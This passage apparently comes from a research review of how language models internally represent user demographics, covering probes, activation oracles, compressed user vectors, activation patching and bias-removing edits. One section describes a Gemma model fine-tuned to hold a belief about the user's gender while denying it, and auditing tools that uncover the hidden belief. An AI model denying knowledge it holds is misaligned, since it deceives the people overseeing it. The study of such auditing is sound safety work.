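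Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, made the decoder's evidence easier to check. An encoder compresses the activation at each token into 16 active concepts from a learned list of 32,768, and the decoder sees only those. On gender and age, which they held out of the training on user attributes, it was about as accurate as a LatentQA decoder with access to the whole residual stream. In one example, the system prompt mentioned "male-pattern genetic predispositions" and the user asked about hormonal imbalances. The active concepts at the user's question included the names Jeff and Luis. (Natural language autoencoders, the subject of a 2026 paper in the Transformer Circuits Thread, go further and turn a whole activation into a written description, which sometimes mentions the user's gender or occupation.)

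### A model trained to hide the user's gender

A cleaner test needs a model with a known belief about its user and a conversation that contains no trace of that belief. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, built such a model from Google's Gemma 2 9B. They fine-tuned one version on 500 user questions about subjects such as health and lifestyle, with answers that always suited a woman, and a second version with answers that suited a man. Further examples trained each version to deny knowing the user's gender when asked. Fine-tuning on a few similar examples can leave unusually obvious traces in a model's activations, so the team mixed in ten times as many unrelated conversations.

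To check that the training had worked, they asked questions with two possible answers, where the right answer depended on the user's gender and the question didn't reveal that gender. The original Gemma scored at or near chance. The fine-tuned models did about as well as the original did when its prompt stated the user's gender.

The team then had a small auditor model, Gemma 3 4B, guess the gender using various tools. These included the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to activations from a middle layer to see which words they make most likely, and a sparse autoencoder, which breaks an activation down into a small number of learned features. Both helped, but a much simpler method worked better. The team wrote the beginning of the audited model's reply, something like "My secret is:", and let the model finish it. On direct questions about gender, this and a similar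 method succeeded more than 90% of the time. Cywiński and colleagues point out that a model can refuse a direct question without using the information it has about the user, so its activations may contain little to find then.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, tried LatentQA on the same models. They trained their decoders, called activation oracles, on a broader set of about a million examples, including Pan and colleagues' questions, yes-or-no classification tasks, and tasks that involve predicting the text just before or after a given activation. They asked the hidden-gender model "What gender do you have on file for me?" and gave the activations to the oracle, which had to answer "Male" or "Female". It was right 97.0% of the time with activations from the whole prompt and 99.5% with only the last ten tokens. That beat the earlier interpretability methods and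 at least matched the trick of starting the model's reply.

Li and colleagues' objection is weak here. Both versions of the model receive the same prompt, so recovering its text would not distinguish them. The oracle is a copy of the original Gemma and was never trained on activations from the fine-tuned versions, so it could not have learned the secret in training. It must have used information in the two versions' activations to tell them apart.

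One of its classification tasks did involve gender, with questions such as whether a passage was about a man. Training on these questions may have helped, but it can't fully explain the result, because an oracle trained only on Pan and colleagues' data reached 91%. That score depended heavily on the learning rate, though. The next-best setting gave 65%, and guessing would give 50%.

This is good evidence that a decoder can find a belief about the user that the model denies having. It is weaker evidence that a decoder can find attributes that users imply in ordinary chat, because fine-tuning gave each model a single assumption about every user, and the model did not infer it from anything the user wrote. There are also only two secrets to find, and the 97% is an average over many runs with the same two models. We can infer little from it about how well an oracle would detect a model's faint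 suspicion, formed over ten messages, that a user is over 60.

### Confident wrong answers

Karvonen and colleagues warn that their oracles often give wrong answers and will usually answer even when their confidence is low, because they were not trained to express uncertainty. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that the released oracles for Alibaba's Qwen3 tend to be vague, and confidently make things up when asked for specifics. Training an oracle on the model it will examine doesn't guarantee better results. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* describes oracles that were trained on a model with a secret word and then failed to name the word, usually without any sign of doubt.

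Some of the trouble comes from the training data. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) argues that many of Pan and colleagues' questions ask for details that a researcher could not easily recover from the activations, which may teach a decoder to guess. Choi and colleagues' filter should reduce this problem, since it keeps only examples where the model's behaviour shows that it has the information. Bauer and colleagues wrote new questions, fed the oracle activations from several layers at once and made other changes, which together raised its score on their benchmark from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance. The improved oracles still often make things up.

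They also found that some apparent failures result from how answers are scored. On a yes-or-no task about whether a model was flattering its user, an oracle was right 50% of the time because it nearly always said "no". But it still gave "yes" a higher probability when "yes" was correct, with an AUC of 0.83. Choi and colleagues' measure, which takes the option with the highest probability, would miss a signal like that. Similarly, a decoder for user attributes could default strongly to "male" and still respond to evidence that the user is a woman.

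Another remedy is to ask the same question several times and accept an answer only if it recurs. On the secret-word task, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When Bauer and colleagues accepted only answers that at least eight of ten samples agreed on, 94.3% were right, but only 19.4% of cases met that threshold. This should remove random guesses about a user, but it would not remove guesses based on a stereotype, because a decoder that associates Linux with men will output "male" all ten times.

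## A compressed vector trained on the model's own beliefs

A decoder with billions of weights can reconstruct the user's words and make its own inferences from them, so it is hard to attribute its answers to the model under study. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026), Holmov and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich trained two matrices instead of a second language model. Together, the matrices have about 0.01% as many parameters as the model under study.

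Choi and colleagues had used revealed beliefs as the target, but on real conversations they found workable indirect questions for only one attribute. Holmov and colleagues used elicited beliefs instead, because a researcher can ask the model a multiple-choice question about the user after any conversation.

### How belief self-distillation works

The researchers first record the model's beliefs about the user. They give it a conversation and a question such as "Which best describes this user's intent?", then read the probability it assigns to each option's letter. For each attribute, they use at least four versions of the question, with different wording and option order, and average the probabilities to get the model's belief. If four versions give "male" probabilities of 0.7, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.6, the model's belief is 60% male.

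The 13 attributes have 44 possible values in total. Five are familiar (gender, continent, education, income and political orientation). The other eight concern the user's mood, reasoning and interactions with AI, such as how much the user trusts it.

The second step uses two copies of the model, a teacher and a student. The teacher reads the conversation. A matrix $A$ compresses its activation at the last token of one layer from 4,096 numbers to 128, which form the user vector $v$. The student receives only the multiple-choice question. A matrix $B$ expands the vector back to 4,096 numbers and adds them to the student's residual stream at the same layer:

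$$v = A\,h_{\text{teacher}}, \qquad h'_{\text{student}} = h_{\text{student}} + B\,v.$$

Both copies stay frozen. Training changes only $A$ and $B$, to minimise the average difference between the elicited belief $b$ and the student's answer $\hat b$ over all conversations $c$ and attributes $a$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{c,a}\big[D_{\text{KL}}(b_a(c)\,\|\,\hat b_a(c))\big], \qquad D_{\text{KL}}(b\,\|\,\hat b) = \sum_k b_k \log \frac{b_k}{\hat b_k}.$$

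If the belief is 60% male, 30% female and 10% non-binary, and the student outputs 80%, 15% and 5%, the loss is $0.6 \log 0.75 + 0.3 \log 2 + 0.1 \log 2 \approx 0.10$. The loss is zero only when the two sets of probabilities match.

The student never sees the conversation, so without the vector it would give the same answers after every one. Any difference in its answers between users must come from the vector's 128 numbers, so a low loss means the vector carries enough information to reproduce the model's beliefs.

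The vector may also carry more than beliefs. A belief over $K$ values has $K - 1$ free numbers, because the probabilities add up to 1, so 31 of the vector's 128 numbers would be enough for all 13 attributes. The rest could hold raw clues, such as a mention of homework, which the student's later layers turn into "school" when the question is about education. Because the student is a copy of the teacher, it would tend to reach the same conclusion. This is a milder form of the decoder problem, since 128 numbers leave little room for the text of a conversation.

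The training data was about 58,000 conversations. Roughly 27,000 came from WildChat, a collection of real people's chats with ChatGPT, and 31,000 were adversarial prompts from a safety dataset. The team added the adversarial prompts because hostile or ill-intentioned users are rare in ordinary chat. They set aside 7,000 conversations for testing and ran all the experiments on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and OLMo 3 7B.

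### Reading and steering with 128 numbers

The team trained linear probes to predict the model's most probable answer for each attribute from the vector. This target suits the study of user models better than survey answers do. To steer the model, they took the difference between the average vectors for two values, such as "male" and "female", and added it to the activations through $B$. The flip rate is the share of multiple-choice answers that this changes as intended. Ordinary steering instead adds the difference between the average full activations.

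| Model | Macro F1: user vector | Macro F1: full activation | Flip rate: user vector | Flip rate: ordinary steering | Flip rate: random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.67 | 0.70 | 78% | 21% | 13% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.68 | 0.72 | 51% | 38% | 27% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.66 | 0.70 | 44% | 21% | 15% |

Compression therefore reduces accuracy very little. Random vectors give a macro F1 of 0.32. The team reports no text baseline, so some of the remaining accuracy may come from topics that reliably lead the model to one answer. The model's answers are also lopsided for some attributes. For example, Llama chose "university" over "school" for 94% of conversations.

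The steering comparison on Llama is less decisive than it looks because the test favours the user vector. The team trained $A$ and $B$ to change answers to these same questions, while ordinary steering had no such training. Because the options rotate, $B$ can't succeed just by making the letter "C" more likely, so it must carry information about the value itself. However, the flip rate measures only how the model describes its user when asked.

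In a second, fairer comparison, the team kept the user vector and the steering difference the same but replaced $B$ with a random matrix of the same kind. The trained $B$ worked better for 85 of 86 pairs of values on Llama, 71 on OLMo and 62 on Qwen. Both versions contain the same information, so the difference in performance comes from where $B$ places it in the residual stream.

Steering one attribute on Llama also changed 37% of the answers about the other twelve. Some of these changes may be reasonable, since a model steered to treat the user as a graduate might well expect more sophisticated reasoning. The attributes also overlap. The directions for trust in AI, tolerance of errors, interaction style and intent have an average cosine similarity of 0.91, so the model hardly distinguishes them. But if steering gender also changes a third of the model's other beliefs, a change in its advice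 is weak evidence that gender was responsible.

The five more familiar attributes were harder to steer than the other eight on every model. On OLMo, their flip rate averaged 50%, compared with 67% for the other eight. Continent flipped only 18% of the time on Qwen, which is lower than the average flip rate for random vectors across all attributes on that model.

The team's evidence of effects on ordinary replies is mostly examples, such as a story with a different protagonist or a different film recommendation. They also report that the intent a model infers affects whether it refuses a request.

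### From inserted cues to natural conversations

The most important result for implied attributes comes from comparing training data. Holmov and colleagues wrote four sentences for each attribute value and placed them in front of 100 everyday tasks. For example, one user says "I don't have much money" and then asks why people have to file tax returns. They trained probes on about 15,000 such messages, using the value in the sentence as the label, and tested the probes on natural conversations, where the label is the model's elicited belief. They also trained probes on the natural conversations and tested them on the constructed messages.

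| Model | Trained on inserted cues, tested on inserted cues | Trained on inserted cues, tested on natural conversations | Trained on beliefs, tested on inserted cues | Trained on beliefs, tested on natural conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.99 | 0.43 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.98 | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.70 |

These are macro F1 scores from the full activations, and chance is about 0.34. The probes trained on inserted cues are almost perfect on text with such cues but barely better than chance on natural conversations. The team infers that inserted cues can produce representations substantially different from the ones a model forms in ordinary conversation. If so, much of the earlier work with probes has measured the wrong representations.

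The near-perfect scores are weaker evidence than they seem, because the test messages combined new tasks with the same sentences, so a probe could reach 0.99 by recognising 176 fixed strings. The team presents these probes as representative of those in *Reading Between the Prompts*, but the printed examples all state the attribute outright, and none is an indirect cue like miso soup. The experiment is closer to a test of whether stated attributes transfer to implied ones.

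The two columns also get their labels from different sources. One uses what the researcher wrote into the message, and the other uses the model's answer about a user who may have revealed nothing. For example, an inserted cue for a user who is sceptical of AI is "I don't really trust AI answers". Someone who asks for a poem about autumn has said nothing like that, but the model must still choose between "skeptical" and "trusting", and its choice becomes the label. A probe that learned to detect declared distrust is right to find none in that conversation, but this still lowers its score. Nobody knows the true attributes of these WildChat users, so when a probe and the multiple-choice answer disagree, the experiment can't show which is more accurate.

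Different labels can't be the whole explanation, though. If the two sets measured unrelated things, probes trained on beliefs would fail on inserted cues, but they don't. On Llama they do slightly better there than on natural conversations. The failure is mostly in the other direction, when probes trained on inserted cues are tested on beliefs. The success of the belief-trained probes also counts against the strong form of the team's reading, because a direction learned from natural conversations evidently responds when a user states the attribute.

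Neither misplaced thresholds nor a lack of information in the new data explains the drop in performance. Thresholds are often wrong when a probe is moved to a new kind of text, as when Gemma's age probe classified every user as a child. But AUC, which depends on ranking rather than thresholds, also fell, from about 1.00 to between 0.65 and 0.66. This is still somewhat above the chance level of 0.5, so a little of the signal does transfer. Garg suggests that the new data may contain less information, but probes trained on beliefs score at least 0.70 on the same conversations with the same labels, so the information is there.

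Narrow training data is a more plausible cause. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, trained probes for three concepts unrelated to demographics and measured how well a probe trained on one kind of conversation worked on the others. On synthetic text, the AUC was 0.98 for whether a situation is high-stakes but 0.80 for whether a reply follows the user's instruction. On real samples, it was 0.87 and 0.59. Within one kind of conversation, a probe typically made half its total gain from 7 to 11 synthetic examples. By that standard, 15,000 messages built from four sentences per value are a very small training set repeated many times. Many directions can separate 176 sentences, and nothing in the training favours the one the model uses for users who never declare anything.

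The contrary evidence fits this explanation. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's probes carried over from statements to names and jobs, but they trained them on far more varied statements and included other people with conflicting attributes. Chen and colleagues trained on thousands of whole conversations, and their probes also worked on comments by real Reddit users. Neither group compared its probes with the model's beliefs, so their results don't directly contradict the new one. But they make it unlikely that probes trained on artificial text generally fail on real text.

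Some evidence also supports the team's reading. *Tracing the Latent Threads*, for example, found neurons that overlap only partly. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* argues that even implicit cues to the same group are not interchangeable, because each carries other signals. A probe that works on names could therefore still fail on dialect.

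The published scores are averages over all 13 attributes, eight of which have little to do with demographics. Gender might transfer well and "evidence preference" not at all. Separate scores for each attribute would help, as would labelling the inserted-cue messages with the model's own multiple-choice answers. If the probes still failed with matching labels and several hundred different sentences per value, the case for separate representations would be much stronger.

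### How far multiple-choice answers measure a belief

The multiple-choice answers supply the training target, the probe labels and the steering test. If they measure the model's beliefs badly, the same error affects all three, and the results would still look consistent.

The answers are moderately stable. On average, 72% to 78% of the versions of a question agree with the majority answer, depending on the model. A model that chose at random would score about 58%, and 69% for attributes with two values, because four random answers usually produce a majority. The agreement is therefore above chance, but weaker than the percentages alone suggest. Wording probably accounts for some of the disagreement. One version contrasts "good-faith" with "abusive" users and another contrasts "adversarial" with "harmless" ones, but many people are adversarial without being abusive.

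The models rarely refuse to answer, and Llama's 14.4% refusal rate for political orientation is the highest for any attribute. Low refusal rates are useful for training, but they come from a format with no way to answer "I can't tell". A model with no belief about the user's gender still spreads its probability over the options, and the probes then learn only which option came first. The averaged beliefs had a normalised entropy of 0.44 to 0.76 depending on the model, where 0 is certainty and 1 is an even spread. With two options, 0.76 corresponds to a split of about 78 to 22.

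Many real conversations probably contain too little evidence for a firm answer about the user. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), annotators checked user attributes that language models had extracted from conversations, and marked far more of them as uncertain or wrong for real conversations than for synthetic ones. Using real conversations avoids artificially inserted cues, but more of the labels will be guesses.

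Researchers disagree about how much the format changes a model's answers. *GYROval* (2026) reviews evidence that forced choices systematically alter them, but also cites one study that found multiple-choice and open-ended answers fairly consistent. Reading letter probabilities does avoid relying on the probabilities a model states when asked. In *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025), these differed markedly from the probabilities implied by the model's token probabilities when it made a choice.

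A model's answer about the user may still be a poor guide to how it treats the user. *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (2025) found systematic inconsistencies between models' predictions of what people would do in a trust game and the models' behaviour when role-playing those people. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) compared the priorities models reported with those implied by their choices, and found something between random behaviour and fully articulated belief. Gemma showed a similar gap when users raised stereotypically female topics.

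*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin, 2026) proposes a stricter standard, under which a model is usefully described as having a belief if a single hidden quantity, inferred from some of its outputs, predicts its answers to new prompts. Highly capable models met this standard, but predictability generally rose with capability, so models with seven or eight billion parameters may not meet it. A similar test of a user vector would decode "low income" from it and then check whether the model recommends cheaper hotels to that user than to others who make the same request. The steered stories and recommendations hint at such a link, but they come from altering the vector, not from the values it takes in ordinary conversation.

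### The default user

Most of a user vector is the same for everyone. Its cosine similarity with the average vector is between 0.89 and 0.92, depending on the model. At a similarity of 0.9, the shared part accounts for $0.9^2 = 81\%$ of the squared length, and the remaining 19% distinguishes one user from another.

Holmov and colleagues call the average vector the "default user." Their probes decode it as a middle-income, apolitical, emotionally neutral European man with benign intentions, but only the benign intentions are decoded with high confidence (0.98).

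They attribute this default partly to the corpus. Because WildChat consists of ordinary chats, they describe the default as the user a model expects in real-world interactions. But more than half of the training data is adversarial prompts, so an average over all of it doesn't describe a realistic population. Transformer activations also tend to cluster around a common direction whatever the text is about, so some of the shared component may have nothing to do with users.

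*What gives you away* provides some independent support for the male default. Adding one emoji changed the predicted gender in 15% of the relevant messages, always from male to female. But Llama 3.1 8B, one of the three models here, almost always wrote about a woman in Choi and colleagues' third-person stories, so it defaults to a man in one format and a woman in another. This is much easier to explain if each request triggers its own associations than if the model reads a single stored entry for gender.

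### Similar vectors in three models

The three models also arrange their users in similar ways. The team measured this with centred kernel alignment (CKA). For each model, they compare every conversation's vector with every other's, after subtracting the average, which gives a table of similarities. CKA is the cosine similarity between two models' tables, $K$ and $L$:

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{ij} K_{ij} L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij} K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{ij} L_{ij}^2}}.$$

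CKA is high when conversations close together in one model are also close together in the other. The three pairs of models scored between 0.73 and 0.79, compared with 0.01 after the team shuffled the conversations. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and Harvey prove in *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026) that CKA has no unbiased estimator, but the shuffled score suggests that the bias is tiny here.

The inputs are a bigger concern. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) shows that even two networks with random weights can appear similar, because both preserve some of the similarity between the inputs. Shuffling destroys that similarity too, so it doesn't control for this. Half of these inputs are chats and half are adversarial prompts, and any representation that separates the two will produce broadly the same table. The models also learned to encode answers to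 the same 13 questions, and they share the most common answer for eight of them. Calculating CKA within WildChat alone, and comparing it with the CKA for simple text features, would better show how much similarity remains.

The team also tried moving beliefs between models. They found the rotation that best aligns the average vectors for each attribute value in one model with those in another, then applied it to the vectors of individual users the two models disagreed about. The second model's probe decoded the first model's belief 53% to 54% of the time, compared with 30% for a random rotation.

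This seems like stronger evidence, but the rotation is fitted using the names of the values, to bring "female" in one model close to "female" in the other. In 128 dimensions, that can work even if the models have no special geometry in common. If the average vectors in each model were all at right angles to one another and had matching lengths, some rotation would align them perfectly, however the values were paired. A better baseline would fit the rotation after mismatching the values, so that "female" in one model is paired with "low income" in the other. The test also uses only the second model's probe, so it doesn't show whether the transferred vector would change that model's answers.

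## Activation patching and the removal of demographic cues in film recommendations

Unlike probes, decoders and user vectors, activation patching needs no training. Yan and colleagues used it to find the layers through which demographic cues change film recommendations, then tried to remove the cues' effect.

### How activation patching works

Activation patching starts with two conversations, A and B, that lead to different answers. In the earlier pair of questions about exchange rates, A mentions the Eiffel Tower and B mentions Tokyo Tower.

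1. Run the model on A and save its activations.
2. Run it on B and record the output.
3. Run it on B again, but at one layer and one token replace the activation with the one from A. The model computes everything after that point as usual.
4. Repeat for other layers and tokens.

The usual measure of success is the share of the difference between the two runs that the patch recovers:

$$R = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_B}{m_A - m_B}.$$

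$m$ could be the model's raw score (logit) for "euro" minus its score for "yen". If $m$ is 4 in run A, -4 in run B and 2 in the patched run, then $R = 6/8 = 75\%$. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) recommends logit differences over probabilities because probabilities exaggerate effects near a threshold and hide them elsewhere.

Copying an activation from A into B tests whether it is sufficient to produce A's answer, while copying from B into A tests whether it is necessary. Suppose the model answers in euros whenever either of two attention heads supplies "France". Copying one head's activation from A into B is then enough to get euros. If one head's activation is copied from B into A, the answer stays in euros because the other head still supplies "France".

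High recovery means that the copied activation contains information the model uses to reach A's answer. It doesn't identify that information, because the activation includes every difference between the conversations that has reached that point. It also doesn't show that the patched component's own weights implement the behaviour. *Weight Patching* (2026) points out that an activation can matter even when they don't.

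Low recovery is ambiguous too, because the copied activation may not fit its new context, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes. Testing one place at a time can also miss places that work together. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) patched two places at once in GPT-2 small and two Qwen models. In 171 of 185 runs, this made the predicted interaction more than ten times as visible as single patches did.

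### Finding the layers that matter

Matched pairs are hard to construct for implied attributes, so Yan and colleagues had GPT-4o write them. Each of 50 scenarios has five exchanges, and the assistant's turns cover the same topics in every version. Each user message in the cued version contains one cue, such as a food, a hobby or a bit of slang, and the neutral version replaces that cue with a filler. The nine cue conditions are Black, Asian and White; male and female; and child, adolescent, adult and older adult. Users never state their race, gender or age. Every conversation ends with a request for five films.

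The team compared the two lists in two ways. The first, which I will call plot distance, is one minus the cosine similarity between numerical representations of the films' plot summaries. It detects any change between the lists.

The second measure, the group share, is the fraction of the five films that GPT-4o labels as associated with the cued group, minus the same fraction for the neutral list. One extra film raises it by 0.2. One of the researchers relabelled 90 films without seeing GPT-4o's labels, and the two sets of labels matched on 93% of films for race, 83% for gender and only 63% for age.

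Depending on the model, the cues significantly changed the recommendations in four to seven of the nine conditions. Black and child cues did so in all five models (Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen3 8B and 14B, and Phi-4), and White cues in none. The criterion was a little lenient, because a condition counted as significant if either measure had an uncorrected p-value below 0.05.

To choose layers, the team copied the activation at the last token from the cued run into the neutral run, one layer at a time, just after the attention heads had added their output. Patching only the last token avoids the problem that the two conversations have different numbers of tokens. They then compared the model's probabilities for the next token using the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which is 0 when two sets of probabilities match and at most about 0.69. The layer's score is

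$$1 - \frac{\text{JSD}(p_{\text{patched}},\, p_{\text{cued}})}{\text{JSD}(p_{\text{neutral}},\, p_{\text{cued}}) + 0.005},$$

with values outside the range from 0 to 1 cut off. If the neutral run starts at a divergence of 0.20 from the cued run and the patch reduces this to 0.05, the score is $1 - 0.05/0.205 \approx 0.76$. The team dropped the 40% of pairs where the cues changed the output least, averaged the rest, and kept the ten best layers for each condition.

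This procedure tests sufficiency but not necessity, and it measures only the first token of the answer, which is usually the start of the first film's title. It also favours late layers. After the last layer's attention heads have run, the next token depends only on the activation at the last token, so copying that activation reproduces the cued output exactly and scores 1. A high score in a late layer therefore shows that the cue's effect has reached the last token by then, but not that any inference took place in that layer.

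### Following a single edit through the layers

Patching only the last token can't show where in the conversation the signal came from. *What gives you away* comes closer to locating it, because the two messages in each pair differ by a single edit and most of their tokens line up. The author made 520 such edits to 48 messages, selected the ten pairs in each category that changed the probes' outputs most, and patched the tokens the two messages shared.

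In the early layers, the signal was concentrated around the edited words, but it then spread and eventually reached the final token. The median crossing point was around layer 16 for emojis and outright self-disclosure, and around layer 6 for expanded contractions such as "I am" for "I'm". *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) reports a similar shift in a grammatical task, where the effective place to patch moved from the sentence's subject in early layers to the final token in late ones.

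The figure for contractions may not mean much, since those edits barely moved any of the probes. The larger limitation is that the author scored the patches by the probe's reading, not by the model's reply. The experiment therefore traces how information reaches a probe, but the model may not use that information. Patching the same single edits and scoring the replies would be a useful next step.

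### Larger internal differences, larger changes in the films

With the layers chosen, Yan and colleagues measured how far the cues moved the activation at the last token:

$$s = \frac{\lVert A(\text{cued}) - A(\text{neutral}) \rVert}{\lVert A(\text{query alone}) \rVert}.$$

The double bars mean the length of a vector. Dividing by the length of the activation for the bare film request makes layers of different scales comparable. If the cues move the activation by 12 and the activation for the bare request has a length of 80, $s$ is 0.15. The team averaged $s$ over the ten layers and correlated this average with the change in the recommendations across the 50 pairs.

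The highest correlation was 0.87, for Asian cues and plot distance on Llama. For Black cues, the correlations with group share ranged from 0.72 to 0.85 across the five models, and for child cues from 0.48 to 0.80. For White cues, which did not significantly change the films on any model, the correlation with plot distance never exceeded 0.34. The contrast between White cues and the others is weaker evidence than it looks, because films that hardly change leave little variation to correlate with the internal difference.

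The design also makes some correlation likely. The team chose these layers because their activations at the last token shape the next token, so a large difference there will usually produce different films, whatever it represents. $s$ measures only the size of the difference, so it would be the same whether the model had moved towards "this user is Black" or "this conversation is about Kwanzaa".

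The result holds only partly for other requests. On Llama, the correlation between $s$ and the group share for Black cues was 0.85 for films, 0.78 for articles and 0.67 for books. For female cues, it was 0.66 for films but -0.10 for articles and 0.17 for books.

### Two attributes at once

The team also wrote conversations with two cues for one attribute and two for another. As controls, they kept one pair and replaced the other with neutral filler. On the three models tested, the plot distance with both pairs present was 28% to 38% less than the sum of the distances for each pair alone. For example, if one pair alone produced a distance of 0.20 and the other 0.10, both together would produce about 0.19 to 0.22 instead of 0.30.

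Yan and colleagues conclude that the model's output compresses the cues' effects, but the measure itself could produce much of the shortfall. Rewording a conversation can change a few films even without a demographic cue, so every distance probably includes some background change. Suppose this accounts for 0.08 of each shift. The cues then contribute 0.12 and 0.02, and simple addition gives $0.12 + 0.02 + 0.08 = 0.22$. The predicted 0.30 is too high because it counts the background twice. A separate test on the group labels corrects for the neutral list. In that test, the average departure from simple addition was only -0.0007 for the first attribute in each pair, which fits this explanation.

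A few interactions between race and gender cues appeared real. On Llama, conversations with Black and female cues raised the share of films associated with any racial group by 0.216, while those with Black and male cues raised it by 0.004. Only 12 of 405 such comparisons across the five models remained significant after correction for multiple testing.

Inside the model, the difference vector for a mixed conversation was roughly a weighted sum of the vectors for its two controls. The team scored each reconstruction as one minus the ratio of the residual's length to the original vector's length. The average score was 0.65 using both vectors and 0.44 using only the better one. It fell to 0.10 when the team used vectors from another conversation with the same kinds of cue.

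Judging by the last number, much of each difference seems specific to the conversation rather than the group. If the cues mainly made the model represent the user as, say, a Black woman, vectors from one such conversation should help reconstruct those from another, but they barely do.

### Deleting the direction, and reversing it

To delete a cue's effect, Yan and colleagues averaged the difference vectors for an attribute across conversations. They removed the part of this average that lay along the other attribute's direction, scaled the result to length 1, and used it to change the activations while the model wrote its recommendations:

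$$h' = h - \alpha\,(h \cdot \hat v)\,\hat v.$$

Subtracting the component along a direction with a strength $\alpha$ of 1 is directional ablation. With a strength of 5, a component $c$ becomes $c - 5c = -4c$, which is four times as large and points the other way. Suppose the component is 6 after a cued conversation and 4 after a neutral one. Strength 1 sets both to 0. Strength 5 sets them to -24 and -16, which widens the gap between the conversations from 2 to 8, so results at this strength show the effect of steering rather than removal.

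Most of the paper's main results come from the higher strengths. The 18 settings combined three models, three pairs of attributes, and two possible targets in each pair. The share of films associated with the target attribute fell significantly in seven of these settings at whichever strength worked best. An asterisk marks the falls that were also significant at strength 1.

| Model | Cues present | Target | Best strength | Change at best strength | Change at strength 1 |
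|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Race, gender | Race | 2 | -0.030 | -0.017 |
| Mistral 7B | Race, gender | Gender | 5 | -0.169 | -0.009 |
| Mistral 7B | Gender, age | Gender | 5 | -0.039 | -0.005 |
| Mistral 7B | Gender, age | Age | 5 | -0.024 | -0.011* |
| Qwen3 8B | Race, gender | Race | 5 | -0.092 | -0.019* |
| Qwen3 8B | Race, age | Race | 4 | -0.130 | -0.059* |
| Qwen3 8B | Gender, age | Gender | 5 | -0.030 | +0.018 |

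The largest fall in race-associated films at strength 1 is about one film in every three or four lists. Their share didn't fall when the team changed Qwen's activations by the same amount along random directions. This is reasonable causal evidence that something along the averaged direction contributes to Qwen's recommendations, though the effect is small.

In three of the seven settings (race on Llama and gender in both Mistral settings), the films associated with the other attribute stayed the same. The fall in films associated with the targeted attribute was not significant at strength 1 in any of these three, so the evidence for selective control comes from overshooting. On Qwen, targeting race in conversations that also had age cues reduced race-associated films by 0.130 and age-associated films by 0.104.

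The intervention's advantage over prompting is also less clear at strength 1. The paper reports that the intervention was up to 9.2 times as effective on Qwen as a prompt to ignore demographics, but that figure is for plot distance at strength 5. On group share, deleting Qwen's race direction at strength 1 did slightly better than the prompt when age cues were present (-0.059 against -0.049) and worse when gender cues were present (-0.019 against -0.044). On Llama, the prompt reduced the share of gender- and age-associated films by 0.054 to 0.076, more than any deletion did.

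The team also computed directions from conversations in which users stated their group, then used them on conversations that only implied it. These directions shifted the recommendations significantly in all nine comparisons, but less than the directions from implied cues did in eight of them. Stated and implied attributes may therefore share part of a representation. The comparison again uses plot distance at the most effective strength.

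Yan and colleagues attribute the signal to the cues, but acknowledge that their design can't separate a demographic representation from the topics that go with it. The PRISM conversations had the same confound.

### From names to colleges in hiring decisions

An earlier hiring experiment gives somewhat better evidence that a direction can represent a group and not just a topic. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had models screen job applicants. The applicants are people described in the prompt, so their race and gender are not user attributes, but the problem of implied attributes is the same.

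With simple prompts and an instruction not to discriminate, the models treated applicants with different names almost equally. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture, interview rates favoured Black and female applicants by up to 12 percentage points. The models' written reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

Karvonen and Marks removed the gaps with affine editing, which moves the component along a direction to a neutral value instead of to zero:

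$$h' = h - (h \cdot u - b)\,u.$$

Here $u$ is the direction between the two groups' average activations, after some rescaling, and $b$ is the midpoint between their average components along it. If the averages are 6 and 4, the edit gives every activation a component of 5, which is close to the values that occur in ordinary text, while 0 may be far outside that range. In early tests, setting the component to zero worked on Gemma 2 and Mistral but left Gemma 3 unable to give valid answers. Affine editing at every layer and token brought the gaps below 2.5 points on all four open models, usually below 1. It lowered Gemma 3 12B's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, by 3.7 points and the other models' scores by about a point or less.

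They then anonymised the résumés and added membership of a college's alumni network. The models favoured applicants from Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, over those from Georgetown and Emory, which are predominantly White institutions in the same cities. Directions computed from a separate dataset, in which names were the main signal of race, removed most of this gap.

Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that a college may also suggest prestige or academic focus, but a direction learned from names has little reason to contain either. The result therefore links names and colleges, two quite different cues, to one direction that affects a decision. It doesn't settle whether the models inferred each applicant's race or only associated the colleges with Black people. Such transfer also isn't guaranteed. Karvonen and Marks cite earlier work in which an attempt to erase race from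 two smaller models roughly halved the bias but generalised poorly to new prompt templates.

### What deletion leaves behind

A model may still represent an attribute after a researcher has deleted its direction. If two groups have the same average activation, no linear classifier can tell them apart better than chance. LEACE, an erasure method that Karvonen and Marks describe, makes the averages exactly equal. So does deleting the direction between them, at least on the data used to compute that direction.

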